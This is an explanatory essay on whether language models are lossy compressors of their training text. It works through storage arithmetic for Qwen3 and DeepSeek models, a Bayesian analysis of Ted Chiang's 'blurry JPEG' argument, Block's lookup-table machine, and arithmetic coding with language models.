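# Why lossy compression makes language models seem more intelligent than lossless compression would

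## Lossless and lossy compression, and what a language model keeps

Data compression stores information in fewer bits than its original form takes up. Lossless compression lets a computer restore the original exactly, while lossy compression discards some of the data and allows only an approximation. Engineers have worked with this distinction for decades, mostly on documents, pictures and sound. More recently, people have also used it to think about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous collections of text and then produce text.

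In February 2023 the writer Ted Chiang used the distinction between lossless and lossy compression in The New Yorker to explain why chatbots seem clever. He argued that a chatbot rephrases its sources, as a good student does, because it cannot quote them, and that this is part of why it seems to understand them. Whether he is right depends a good deal on how much of its training text a language model retains, and in what form.

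### Zip files and photographs

A compression scheme has an encoder, which turns the original into a shorter string of bits (zeros and ones), and a decoder, which turns that string back into something usable. With a zip file, the decoder restores the original exactly. The zip encoder searches for repetition. When a forty-character phrase occurs a second time, the encoder replaces it with a short pointer ("copy forty characters, starting 900 characters back"), which the decoder follows to restore the phrase.

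No lossless method can shorten every file. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, so at least two originals would have to compress to the same file, and the decoder could not tell which one to restore. Lossless methods can shorten ordinary text because it is repetitive, but they save nothing on random characters.

Lossy methods get around this limit by not requiring exact recovery. Conklin (2026), in *i am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives the example of a phone photo that would take up about 25 megabytes as a raw list of pixel colours but takes up about 3 as a JPEG. The JPEG encoder drops fine variations of colour, such as slight shifts of hue across a patch of sky, because people barely notice them. The decoder can't recover those variations, so the sky looks smoother in the decoded image.

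The rate is the amount of information kept, and the distortion is the difference between the reconstruction and the original. Allowing more distortion lowers the rate. Someone has to decide what counts as distortion, and JPEG's designers decided with a human viewer in mind. Conklin calls this kind of compression "opinionated about the receiver". An astronomer measuring the brightness of single pixels would find the same JPEG file badly damaged.

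### Surprisal

The number of bits needed to record an event depends on how probable the event was. An event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is called its surprisal. A fair coin comes up heads with probability 1/2, so recording one toss takes 1 bit. Recording one roll of a fair die takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

Suppose the die is loaded so that it shows a six half the time and each other face one time in ten. A six then has a surprisal of 1 bit and any other face 3.32 bits, so the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3.32, or 2.16 bits a roll. A clerk who recorded the same rolls with a code designed for a fair die would use 2.58 bits a roll. Knowing about the loading therefore saves 0.42 bits a roll. If the clerk wrongly believed a fair die was loaded and used the loaded-die code, the record would average 2.93 bits a roll instead of 2.58. Better prediction means shorter codes for any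 sequence of symbols, including text.

### Tokens, parameters and training loss

A language model's symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba are convenient examples because Alibaba publishes many of them and outlines how they were trained. Qwen's documentation page *Key Concepts* shows "tokenization" split into "token" and "ization". The method starts with single bytes (eight bits each, enough for one English letter) and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the planned size. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives that size as 151,669 tokens for the Qwen3 models.

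The model uses the tokens so far to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine this calculation, and a model has hundreds of millions to trillions of them. They start out random. During training, a program goes through the text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. A chatbot writes by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the end of the text, and repeating.

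The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of T tokens x₁ … x_T it is

loss = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all positions t. This is simply the average surprisal. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, that position adds 0.15 bits to the sum. Had it given "Paris" one chance in a thousand, the position would add 10 bits. (Most training software uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) Training a language model thus amounts to searching for parameters that would let a coder record the training text in as few bits as possible, a point that Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out in detail.

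A model that spread its probability evenly over Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,669 tokens would have a loss of 17.2 bits per token. Greene measured Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model of the family, on a megabyte of English news articles from 2026, a year after the model's release, and got 0.60 bits per byte. A token is somewhat under five bytes, so this is a little less than 3 bits per token. Gzip, a common compression program, compressed the same articles to 3.03 bits per byte, five times as much.

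### The training text and the size of the model

Qwen3-14B is far too small to contain an uncompressed copy of its training text. *Qwen3 14B Instruct*, the model card of a modified copy, lists 14.8 billion parameters, which take up 29.6 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* puts the training text at 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. At four bytes per token, that is 144 terabytes, about 4,900 times the size of the model.

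The figure of four bytes per token is an average over very mixed material. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that Qwen3's tokens average 4.64 bytes on English web pages and 3.34 on French ones. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports that Qwen3's tokens average 3.28 bytes on program code and 2.85 on mathematics. The ratio would be about 3,600 to one at three bytes per token and about 6,100 to one at five, so the uncertainty hardly matters here.

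The ratio varies far more between models. Every Qwen3 model, including the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, learned from the same 36 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's large open models learned from far fewer tokens per parameter. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model with 748 billion total parameters trained on 45 trillion tokens, seven eighths of them text only.

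| Model | Weights at two bytes per parameter | Training text at four bytes per token | Text to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 GB | 144 TB | 120,000 to 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.6 GB | 144 TB | 4,900 to 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.5 TB | 158 TB (text-only part) | 105 to 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.2 TB | 132 TB | 41 to 1 |

These ratios compare the weights with raw text, but a fairer comparison would first compress the text losslessly with the best known method. At the 0.60 bits per byte that Greene measured, the 144 terabytes would shrink to about 10.8 terabytes, still about 365 times the size of Qwen3-14B's weights.

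The weights hold less information than their file size suggests. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can lower its loss only by storing the data. The amount stored rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised this limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits on average. If the figure carries over to Qwen3-14B, that model could store about 6.7 gigabytes, or one bit for every 680 tokens of its training text, which is roughly a page of print.

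For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same two estimates give about 9.9 terabytes of compressed text against 0.7 terabytes of capacity. That ratio of 14 to one is a much narrower margin, and both estimates are rough. Morris and colleagues took their capacity figure from models of at most 20 million parameters, and the 0.60 figure comes from one megabyte of English news. Training collections also contain redundant material, such as the trillions of synthetic tokens that the Qwen team generated with older models, so the token count overstates the amount of distinct text. We can safely conclude that a model the size of Qwen3-14B can hold only a small fraction of its training text exactly. The largest open models probably cannot hold most of theirs exactly either, but the arithmetic alone is less conclusive for them.

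### What training keeps

Engineers decided in advance what information JPEG compression discards, but nobody specifies this for a language model. Training keeps whatever lowers the model's average surprisal and discards what would do little to lower it.

Suppose a seven-digit phone number with no pattern in it occurs once in the training text. Its surprisal is about 23 bits, so storing it saves 23 bits. A regularity of grammar or style that lowers surprisal by only a hundredth of a bit per token saves 360 billion bits over 36 trillion tokens. That is 45 gigabytes, more than the weights of Qwen3-14B. Training therefore strongly favors regularities that apply everywhere. A fact that appears on thousands of pages also has a good chance of being kept, and a passage that recurs often enough can even be kept word for word, but a detail from a single page is usually lost.

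Morris and colleagues observed something similar when they moved from random sequences to real text. Their models first stored details of individual samples. Once the data exceeded the models' capacity, they stored less of this detail and began to perform better on unseen text. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store each sample separately has to share information between samples, and this shared information carries over to new text.

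DeepSeek's models suggest that when space is short, a language model loses factual knowledge before reasoning ability. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro has 1,600 billion, but they trained on nearly the same amount of text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares the untuned versions of both. On a test of short factual questions, V4-Flash scores 30.1 and V4-Pro scores 55.2. Their scores are much closer on a set of hard reasoning tasks, at 86.9 and 87.5, and on grade-school mathematics, at 90.8 and 92.6. Size isn't the only difference, since V4-Pro also does more computation per token, and the reasoning scores may be close together because they are near their ceiling. On a harder mathematics test, the gap widens to seven points. Still, the factual gap is by far the largest of these, and *DeepSeek-V4* attributes the smaller model's weaker knowledge to its size.

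Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) claim in *Learning is Forgetting* that training is lossy compression, and that the goal of predicting the following text determines what is kept. They use a measure from information theory. Let X be the preceding text, Y the text that follows, and Z the model's internal representation. I(X;Z) is the information Z carries about X, and I(Y;Z) is the information it carries about Y. The best compression for a given tolerance β minimizes I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z), so Z keeps information about X only to the extent that it helps predict Y. In OLMo2 7B, an open model whose training they could follow stage by stage, the representations first gained information and later lost the part that didn't help prediction.

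This is consistent with the account above, but the estimates rest on contexts of a few tokens at most. They also describe how the model represents a text it is processing, not what its weights retain of the training data.

### Wording and content

Storing the content of a text and storing its exact wording take separate bits. Suppose there are a thousand equally natural ways to write that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. A model that has stored this fact can give all thousand sentences a reasonable probability, so the fact helps it predict whichever one appears. To reproduce the sentence that one author wrote, the model would need another log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and those bits would help with that sentence only. Training therefore favors storing the fact over the exact wording.

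Language models also lose content. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews attempts to measure how many facts fit into a model. One used invented facts and measured about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Another estimated that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a free online database, would take around a trillion parameters and a hundred passes over the data. Qwen3-14B has about a seventieth as many parameters, and even the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model missed 45 percent of the factual questions above.

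How lossy a language model is thus depends on how we measure distortion. A good paraphrase has more distortion than a copy with every tenth letter missing if we count the characters that differ from the original, but it may have none if we count the statements whose meaning has changed.

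## The argument that paraphrase looks like understanding

People who ask ChatGPT a question usually get a paraphrase, an answer that more or less agrees with what others have written on the Web but uses different words. Chiang's essay, published on 9 February 2023, is about what we conclude from these paraphrases. The programmer Simon Willison called its central analogy "brilliant" the same day in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), but others soon objected to it.

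Chiang compares ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web. Much of the information is still there, but anyone who wants an exact sequence of bits will get only an approximation. We can see when a photograph is blurred, but ChatGPT's approximations are grammatical sentences, so they look as sharp as any other text. The blog post *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web* quotes the passage in which Chiang extends the comparison to hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that chatbots sometimes produce.

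Chiang describes the way ChatGPT fills its gaps as interpolation. An image program can estimate a lost pixel by averaging the pixels nearby, and Chiang thinks ChatGPT does something similar with text. Punya Mishra, in *ChatGPT as a blurry jpeg of the web*, quotes his example, a description of losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. Chiang says ChatGPT takes two points in "lexical space" and generates the text that would lie between them.

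GPT-3, an earlier model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, failed at elementary arithmetic but sometimes seemed to write college-level essays well. One possible explanation is that arithmetic is a special case, and that in subjects such as economics the statistical regularities of text do amount to knowledge of the world. Chiang thinks there is a simpler explanation.

### The argument in five steps

1. If ChatGPT's compression were lossless, it would answer every question with a word-for-word quotation from a relevant web page.
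2. We would then think it only slightly better than a search engine.
3. In students, reciting a text from memory is no sign of learning, while restating it in their own words is.
4. ChatGPT restates because its compression is lossy. It no longer has the wording of most pages, so it could not quote them.
5. Its restating is therefore weak evidence that it understands.

Chiang's own conclusion is stronger than the fifth step. In the passage that Mishra quotes, Chiang writes that rephrasing "creates the illusion that ChatGPT understands the material". The word "illusion" implies that ChatGPT does not understand the material, which the first four steps do not show. They give a reason why ChatGPT would paraphrase whether or not it understood anything, and this can only make paraphrase weaker evidence of understanding.

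The fourth step fits the storage figures for a model the size of Qwen3-14B, which has room for only a small fraction of its training text. The first step is more doubtful because it assumes that a system able to quote would only quote, whereas an actor who knows *Hamlet* by heart can also explain the plot.

### The argument as a calculation

Bayes's rule makes the difference between "weak evidence" and "illusion" precise. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and the rule says to multiply the odds by it:

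odds after = odds before × P(paraphrase | understanding) / P(paraphrase | no understanding).

The numbers that follow are invented. Nobody has measured them, and they serve only to show how the argument works.

Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a student understood a chapter on inflation. Suppose also that a student who understood it would explain it in their own words with probability 0.9, and one who didn't would do so with probability 0.2, since most of those students would recite the chapter or get muddled. If the student explains it in their own words, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the odds that they understood it go from even to 4.5 to 1, and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

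A system that can rarely quote will paraphrase nearly every time. If the probability that it paraphrases is 0.95 with understanding and 0.9 without, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and a paraphrase raises the probability of understanding from 0.5 to 0.51. The table adds two other starting probabilities.

| Who paraphrases | Probability with understanding | Probability without | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
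|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.9 | 0.2 | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| System that rarely can quote | 0.95 | 0.9 | 10.5% | 51% | 90.5% |

A person who thought it 90 percent likely that ChatGPT understands economics, perhaps because it had solved some unfamiliar problems, would still think so after accepting every step of Chiang's argument. A person who started at 10 percent would stay near 10 percent. The argument removes a reason for believing that ChatGPT understands, and it does not prove that understanding is absent. For paraphrase to count against understanding, a system would have to be more likely to paraphrase without understanding than with it, and nothing in the five steps suggests that. (Chiang's essay of June 2026 in The Atlantic, which Toohey (2026), in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, summarizes, makes a different claim, that language models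 are not conscious.)

Once we know that a chatbot cannot quote, its hundredth paraphrase adds almost nothing to the evidence from its first, because the same missing wording causes all of them. If the paraphrases were independent, twenty-eight of them, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would together be as strong as the student's single explanation.

The 0.9 figure is the most open to dispute. Students forget wording too, yet we still treat their paraphrases as evidence of understanding. A student who has neither understood nor memorized a chapter usually has nothing coherent to say about it, which is why 0.2 seems about right. The 0.9 is right only if a system without understanding can produce coherent, relevant restatements nearly every time. Losing the exact wording does not by itself give a system that ability, since deleting every tenth letter of an encyclopedia also loses the exact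 wording but only makes the text look damaged.

Chiang's fourth step explains why ChatGPT does not quote, but not why what it writes instead is so often sensible. He relies on interpolation to explain that. If interpolation without understanding produced a good restatement only half the time, the 0.9 would become 0.5 and the probability of understanding would be 0.66. If it did so one time in five, as in the student's case, the probability would be 0.83.

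### A machine that copies and seems clever

Steps 1 and 2 imply that a program that only copies would not impress us, but *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes one that would impress almost anyone.

Block uses an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a large and clever team of programmers listing every conversation in which the second speaker's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might use those that Block's Aunt Bertha would have given.

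The machine stores this list. When the judge types an opening sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with exactly that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on for the rest of the hour.

This process is lossless, since every reply is an exact copy of a stored sentence, but the judge would still find the machine a sensible and perhaps witty conversational partner. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence that he is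 intelligent.

Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine has that capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence, so how a system arrives at its answers must matter too. Philosophers still disagree about this, and Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Both views are a problem for Chiang's second step, because it concerns only how a copying system would seem to us.

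Block's machine would seem clever when a chatbot that quoted web pages would not, mainly because the judge cannot recognize the machine's answers as copies. The programmers never published their conversations, whereas anybody can look up a web page. Suppose a lossless chatbot answered a question about interest rates with a paragraph from an obscure textbook, without quotation marks. Readers who knew the textbook would see that the chatbot was working as a search engine, but other readers would probably be as impressed as they would be by a paraphrase. Teachers who mark plagiarized essays face the same difficulty. Chiang's second step, that we would think little of a lossless chatbot, therefore holds only if we can tell that it is quoting.

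Copied text also has to fit the question. Block's programmers wrote each reply for one exact conversation, but people wrote web pages for other readers. In early 2023, probably no web page described a lost sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence, so a chatbot that could only quote would have had nothing to quote if asked for one. Some of the ChatGPT output that impressed people therefore did not paraphrase any particular source, and the comparison with a quoting chatbot does not account for it.

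### Why a language model cannot be Block's machine

Nobody could build Block's machine, because he estimates that an hour's test would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible for his argument to work, and the same is true if we use the machine to test what would impress us.

However, the machine can explain how chatbots work only if it fits into a real computer. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. English speech carries about 5 bits per word at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits a second. After t seconds there are about 2^(16.7t) possible conversations, and the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each. Shieber generously allows one bit in every Planck volume, a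 unit so small that a proton would contain more than 10⁵⁹ of them. A machine the size of the universe would then run out of storage after about 37 seconds. Light could not cross a machine that large in time to fetch an answer, and accounting for this lowers the limit to about 27 seconds.

More storage hardly helps, since doubling it makes room for only one more bit of conversation, or 0.06 seconds. Qwen3-14B's weights take up 29.6 gigabytes, or about 2³⁸ bits. On Shieber's assumptions, a lookup table of that size would cover 38 bits of conversation, or seven to eight words. Qwen3-14B can respond sensibly to prompts hundreds of times longer, so it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

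Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports an argument that critics made against the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a program that passes the Turing test without understanding anything. The critics granted that a gigantic lookup table would not understand its answers. But they said that if a compact and efficient program passed the test, we could explain its success only by supposing that it had representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it. If the critics are right, a small system without understanding could not restate things well on every subject, and the disputed 0.9 is much too high.

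Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns a similar idea into a definition. A system memorizes if its description must grow with the number of different outputs it can produce, and it knows a subject if its description stays the same size while the number of correct outputs grows without limit. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not contain the answer to 13 × 12, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, and adding answers makes the table larger. A short program for long multiplication handles numbers of any length, so by this definition it knows multiplication. Chiang could accept that without agreeing that the program understands anything. The definition does, however, distinguish whether a model is small from whether it merely stores answers.

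A sceptic can avoid the size problem by giving up the pure lookup table. Block suggests a hybrid that stores a modest number of conversations and handles everything else with a bag of tricks, like the keyword tricks in an early program that imitated a psychiatrist. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers the modern version of this idea, that language models memorize many answers and adapt them to new questions with shallow rules of thumb. The paper counters it with an experiment in which a model learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, like the hours on a clock). The model first memorized the sums in its training data, then learned a general method of calculating them, and afterwards lost the memorized answers. This is good evidence that training can replace stored answers with a method, at least for one narrow task in which a short method exists, but there may be no such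 method for writing about economics.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) propose using Block's machine as a null hypothesis, so that we assume a language model merely retrieves text unless the evidence forces us to reject that assumption. They compare such a model to a student who copies test answers from a key found on the Internet. They themselves think language models can retrieve long passages but can also blend patterns from their training text flexibly enough to produce new text.

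This closely resembles Chiang's interpolation, but they draw a different lesson from it. They point out that many empiricist philosophers have held that sufficiently flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence. Chiang treats interpolation as an alternative to understanding, but if these philosophers are right, whether it is one depends on what the system interpolates between. Averaging neighbouring pixels takes no grasp of what the photograph shows, but working out what an economist would conclude about a case midway between two familiar ones might take some grasp of economics.

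### Frozen concentrate

A week after the essay appeared, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow liked the essay but thought it described the wrong kind of compression. JPEG is meant to recreate one particular picture, but ChatGPT doesn't need to recreate any particular article, because for most topics many possible articles would be as good as the one that exists. Fortnow suggests thinking of everything people have written as a random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a juice factory removes water to make frozen concentrate, and the chatbot adds fresh randomness when it writes.

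The mathematics behind this starts from Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Instead of describing x directly, we can describe a set S of texts that contains it and then say which member of the set it is. If a program p describes the set, picking out one of its |S| members takes another log₂ |S| bits. Fortnow is interested in the shortest p for which

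|p| + log₂ |S| ≈ K(x).

When this holds, x is a typical member of S. The program contains everything systematic about the text, and the remaining bits encode arbitrary choices.

Suppose an encyclopedia article has a hundred sentences, and each could be written in a thousand equally good ways. The article then has 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, possible versions, and it takes about 997 bits to specify the one its author wrote. A system that has kept the article's content but discarded those bits can choose a wording for each sentence at random. The result will almost certainly differ from the original, but by assumption it is just as good.

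On this view, calling the change of wording "blur" is misleading, because a reader who wants to learn about the topic loses nothing by it. One commenter on the post replied that Chiang's analogy still works if the "original picture" is the knowledge in the training text and not its exact bytes. The disagreement is over whether to measure distortion in characters or in statements.

Fortnow's reply does not refute Chiang's fifth step. A system that fills in wording at random will paraphrase almost every time, whether or not it understands, so paraphrasing remains poor evidence of understanding. But the reply does change where we should look for better evidence. The set S has to include good articles and exclude bad ones, so p must capture the difference between them, and a system with such a p for economics would have kept a great deal about economics. No real system has the ideal p. Fortnow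 notes that no algorithm can find it in general and that a useful program must also run in reasonable time, so chatbots will sometimes make mistakes.

The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, accepts that JPEG and language models are both lossy compression but argues that the loss is undesirable in JPEG and useful in a language model. Cho compares probability distributions instead of individual files. Compression replaces the distribution of existing texts or pictures with a simpler one that does not quite match. Some of the mismatch comes from making things probable that were not in the original. These additions are unwanted in a compressed photograph, but they allow a language model to generalize by giving a high probability to a good sentence that nobody has written before.

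The same mismatch also lets a model give a high probability to false sentences. Cho acknowledges this and calls it "hallucination." The passage about the sock in the style of the Declaration and an invented court case are both new texts that resemble the training data. So we cannot tell whether a given new sentence comes from a grasp of the subject from the fact that the model's compression is lossy.

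### The simulator analogy

Domenic Denicola's reply is the most hostile of the early ones. Denicola calls Chiang's analogy "wrong and misleading" and prefers one from "Simulators", an essay by a writer known as Janus, in which a language model is a simulator that runs on text. The prompt sets the initial conditions, and the model predicts what text would come next. ChatGPT is one of the characters it can simulate, a bland and long-winded assistant that OpenAI's later training made the default.

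Denicola's best argument is that the same model performs differently as different characters. The default assistant could fail a simple word problem that the model got right when asked to simulate a college algebra teacher. If the model were only a blurred copy of the Web, we would expect it to be equally blurred each time. Chiang could answer that text by algebra teachers is more reliable than text in general, and that the prompt merely directs the model to a sharper part of the picture. That seems fair, but Chiang would then be conceding that what a model can do depends on more than how much wording it has lost.

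Denicola also objects to the inference that a system trained to predict text only predicts text. By the same reasoning, people in conversation would be "just" moving their muscles in ways that maximize their expected number of offspring, since evolution selected them for that. This is a good objection to arguments based only on the training objective. Chiang's argument about paraphrase starts from the loss of wording, so it does not depend on that inference.

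A language model would produce new wording automatically whether it is a simulator or a blurry JPEG. A simulated economist would word an answer differently each time, whether the simulation contained any economics or only an economist's way of speaking. Denicola's case for taking the models seriously rests on other evidence, such as the C+ to B grades ChatGPT had earned on graduate-level exams by early 2023. Rephrasing a textbook would account for some of those marks, and how many depends on how much the questions differed from anything in the training text.

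## How one model can copy exactly or approximately

Chiang describes lossy compression as a property of ChatGPT itself. In his account, it has lost the wording of most pages, so it has to rephrase them. But a language model only computes probabilities, and another program has to turn them into text. A chatbot's program writes paraphrases, but a different program can use the same model, with the same weights, to restore any text exactly if it also receives a string of extra bits.

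### Arithmetic coding

That program is an arithmetic coder, which uses a method from the 1970s to represent a whole text as one number between 0 and 1. Suppose the text is "It rained again" and each word is a single token. The model gives "It" a probability of 1/2 as the first token, "rained" a probability of 1/4 after "It", and "again" a probability of 1/8 after "It rained".

The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all the tokens in the vocabulary, in a fixed order, giving each token a share as wide as its probability. In this example, "It" has the share from 0 to 0.5. The encoder then divides this share in proportion to the model's probabilities for the token after "It". The encoder keeps the share for "rained" and repeats the procedure for "again".

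| Token | Probability | Interval the encoder keeps | Bits this adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| rained | 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 10 |
| again | 1/8 | 0.328125 to 0.34375 | 101 |

The final interval is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64 wide, and any number inside it identifies the text. In binary, the numbers in this interval are exactly those that begin 0.010101, so the encoder only has to send the six bits 010101. The tokens' surprisals of 1, 2 and 3 bits also add up to six bits.

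The decoder has the model but not the text. It reads the six bits as the number 0.328125, runs the model to get the probabilities for the first token, and divides the interval just as the encoder did. The number lies in the share of "It", so that is the first token. The decoder then runs the model on "It", divides the interval from 0 to 0.5, and finds the number in the share of "rained". Repeating this step gives "again".

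The boundaries in this example fall on binary fractions, but they usually don't, and the encoder then needs slightly more bits than the total surprisal. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) puts the excess at no more than two bits for the whole text, whatever its length.

The six bits are the residual, the corrections that turn the model's predictions into the exact original. They work only if the encoder and decoder use identical probabilities. If the decoder's model gave "It" a probability of 0.3, the number 0.328 would fall in another token's share, and the rest of the text would probably come out wrong too. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* gives this as the reason people predict text well but cannot compress it losslessly. No two people agree exactly on how probable a sentence is, and one person's estimates change over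 time.

### The same decoder without the residual

A chatbot has no residual to read. It picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so it would write "It rained again" with a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64.

This is also the chance that six coin tosses would produce 010101. Mazor and colleagues use this connection to turn a compressor into a text generator. They feed random bits to the decoder, which then writes a new text instead of restoring one that was compressed.

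A decoder can also restore part of a message exactly and make up the rest. If it received only the bits 010, followed by random bits, it would restore "It rained" and then pick the last word by chance. Some image compressors deliberately work this way. *Flux as a Codec* (2026) describes how the sender transmits less than the full picture and a model at the receiving end fills in the rest.

The odds get much worse with length. At the rate that Greene measured for news articles, an exact copy of a 100-token passage takes about 280 bits, so random sampling would reproduce the passage about once in 10⁸⁴ attempts. (A passage that the model has memorized is an exception, because nearly every token in it has a probability close to 1 and there is almost no residual.)

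The same model would probably look like a kind of zip program to someone who saw only its exact copies, but might seem to understand the subject to someone who saw only its sampled text. Both outputs come from the same weights, so any grasp it has of the subject is the same in both cases. Chiang is right that paraphrasing is weak evidence that a model understands a subject, but exact quotation is equally weak evidence that it doesn't.

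### Measurements on real text

Researchers were already combining neural networks with arithmetic coding in the 1990s. Recent work on large language models largely follows *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023). *Language Modeling Is Compression* tested several models, including DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, mainly on enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. Gzip reduced the file to 32.3 percent of its original size. Chinchilla reduced it to 8.3 percent, even though it had to process the file in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes. With the same limit, gzip reduced the file only to 48.1 percent.

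Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, but it compressed patches of greyscale photographs to less than half their size, while PNG, a format designed for images, did not. Random bytes came out at 100.8 percent of their original size, but a decoder could still have restored them exactly. The arithmetic coder guarantees an exact copy with any model, and a better model only makes the code shorter.

Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so some of its advantage on enwik9 may come from pages it had partly memorized. Greene reduced this problem by testing the Qwen3 models on 2026 news articles and a papal encyclical, all newer than the models. Greene used *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's last novel, as an example of very unusual prose. The figures are in bits per byte, so the figure for uncompressed text would be 8.

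| Compressor | News, 2026 | Encyclical, 2026 | *Finnegans Wake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

Even the smallest Qwen3 model needs less than a third as many bits for the news as zstd, a newer compression program than gzip. Joyce's wording is much harder to predict than a journalist's, so Qwen3-14B needs three times as many bits per byte for Joyce as for the news.

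Copying text this way is slow, because the decoder must recover each token before it can predict the next. *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* (2026) measured a public implementation at 14.3 kilobytes of Wikipedia text per second. At that speed, decoding enwik9 would take more than 19 hours.

We can also turn an ordinary compressor into a predictor by treating a continuation as more probable if it makes the compressed file shorter. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip and had it complete photographs from their left halves. The results were much noisier than Chinchilla's.

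Mazor and colleagues offer an explanation for such poor results. They prove that prediction and compression are equivalent, to within two bits, if the compressor's codes keep the alphabetical order of the texts, as arithmetic codes do. Without this condition, a compressor can reach the shortest possible average length even if there is no efficient way to use it to predict well. This second result relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

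### Counting the weights

The table above leaves out the size of the decoder. Greene's megabyte of news compresses to 378 kilobytes with gzip and 75 kilobytes with Qwen3-14B, but decoding those 75 kilobytes requires the model, whose weights take up 14 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter.

A two-part code counts both. For a model M and a text x₁ … x_T,

total length = L(M) + Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

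where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and the sum is the residual. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) presents this as the most direct form of the minimum description length principle, which says to choose the model that makes the total smallest.

Without L(M), a programmer could cheat by putting a copy of the file inside the decoder and "compressing" the file to nothing, as Mahoney points out. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* describes the two extremes. A model that gives the text a probability of 1 leaves no residual, but it has to contain the entire text. A model that gives every text of that length the same probability takes almost no space, but its residual is as long as the text. A useful model lies between these extremes.

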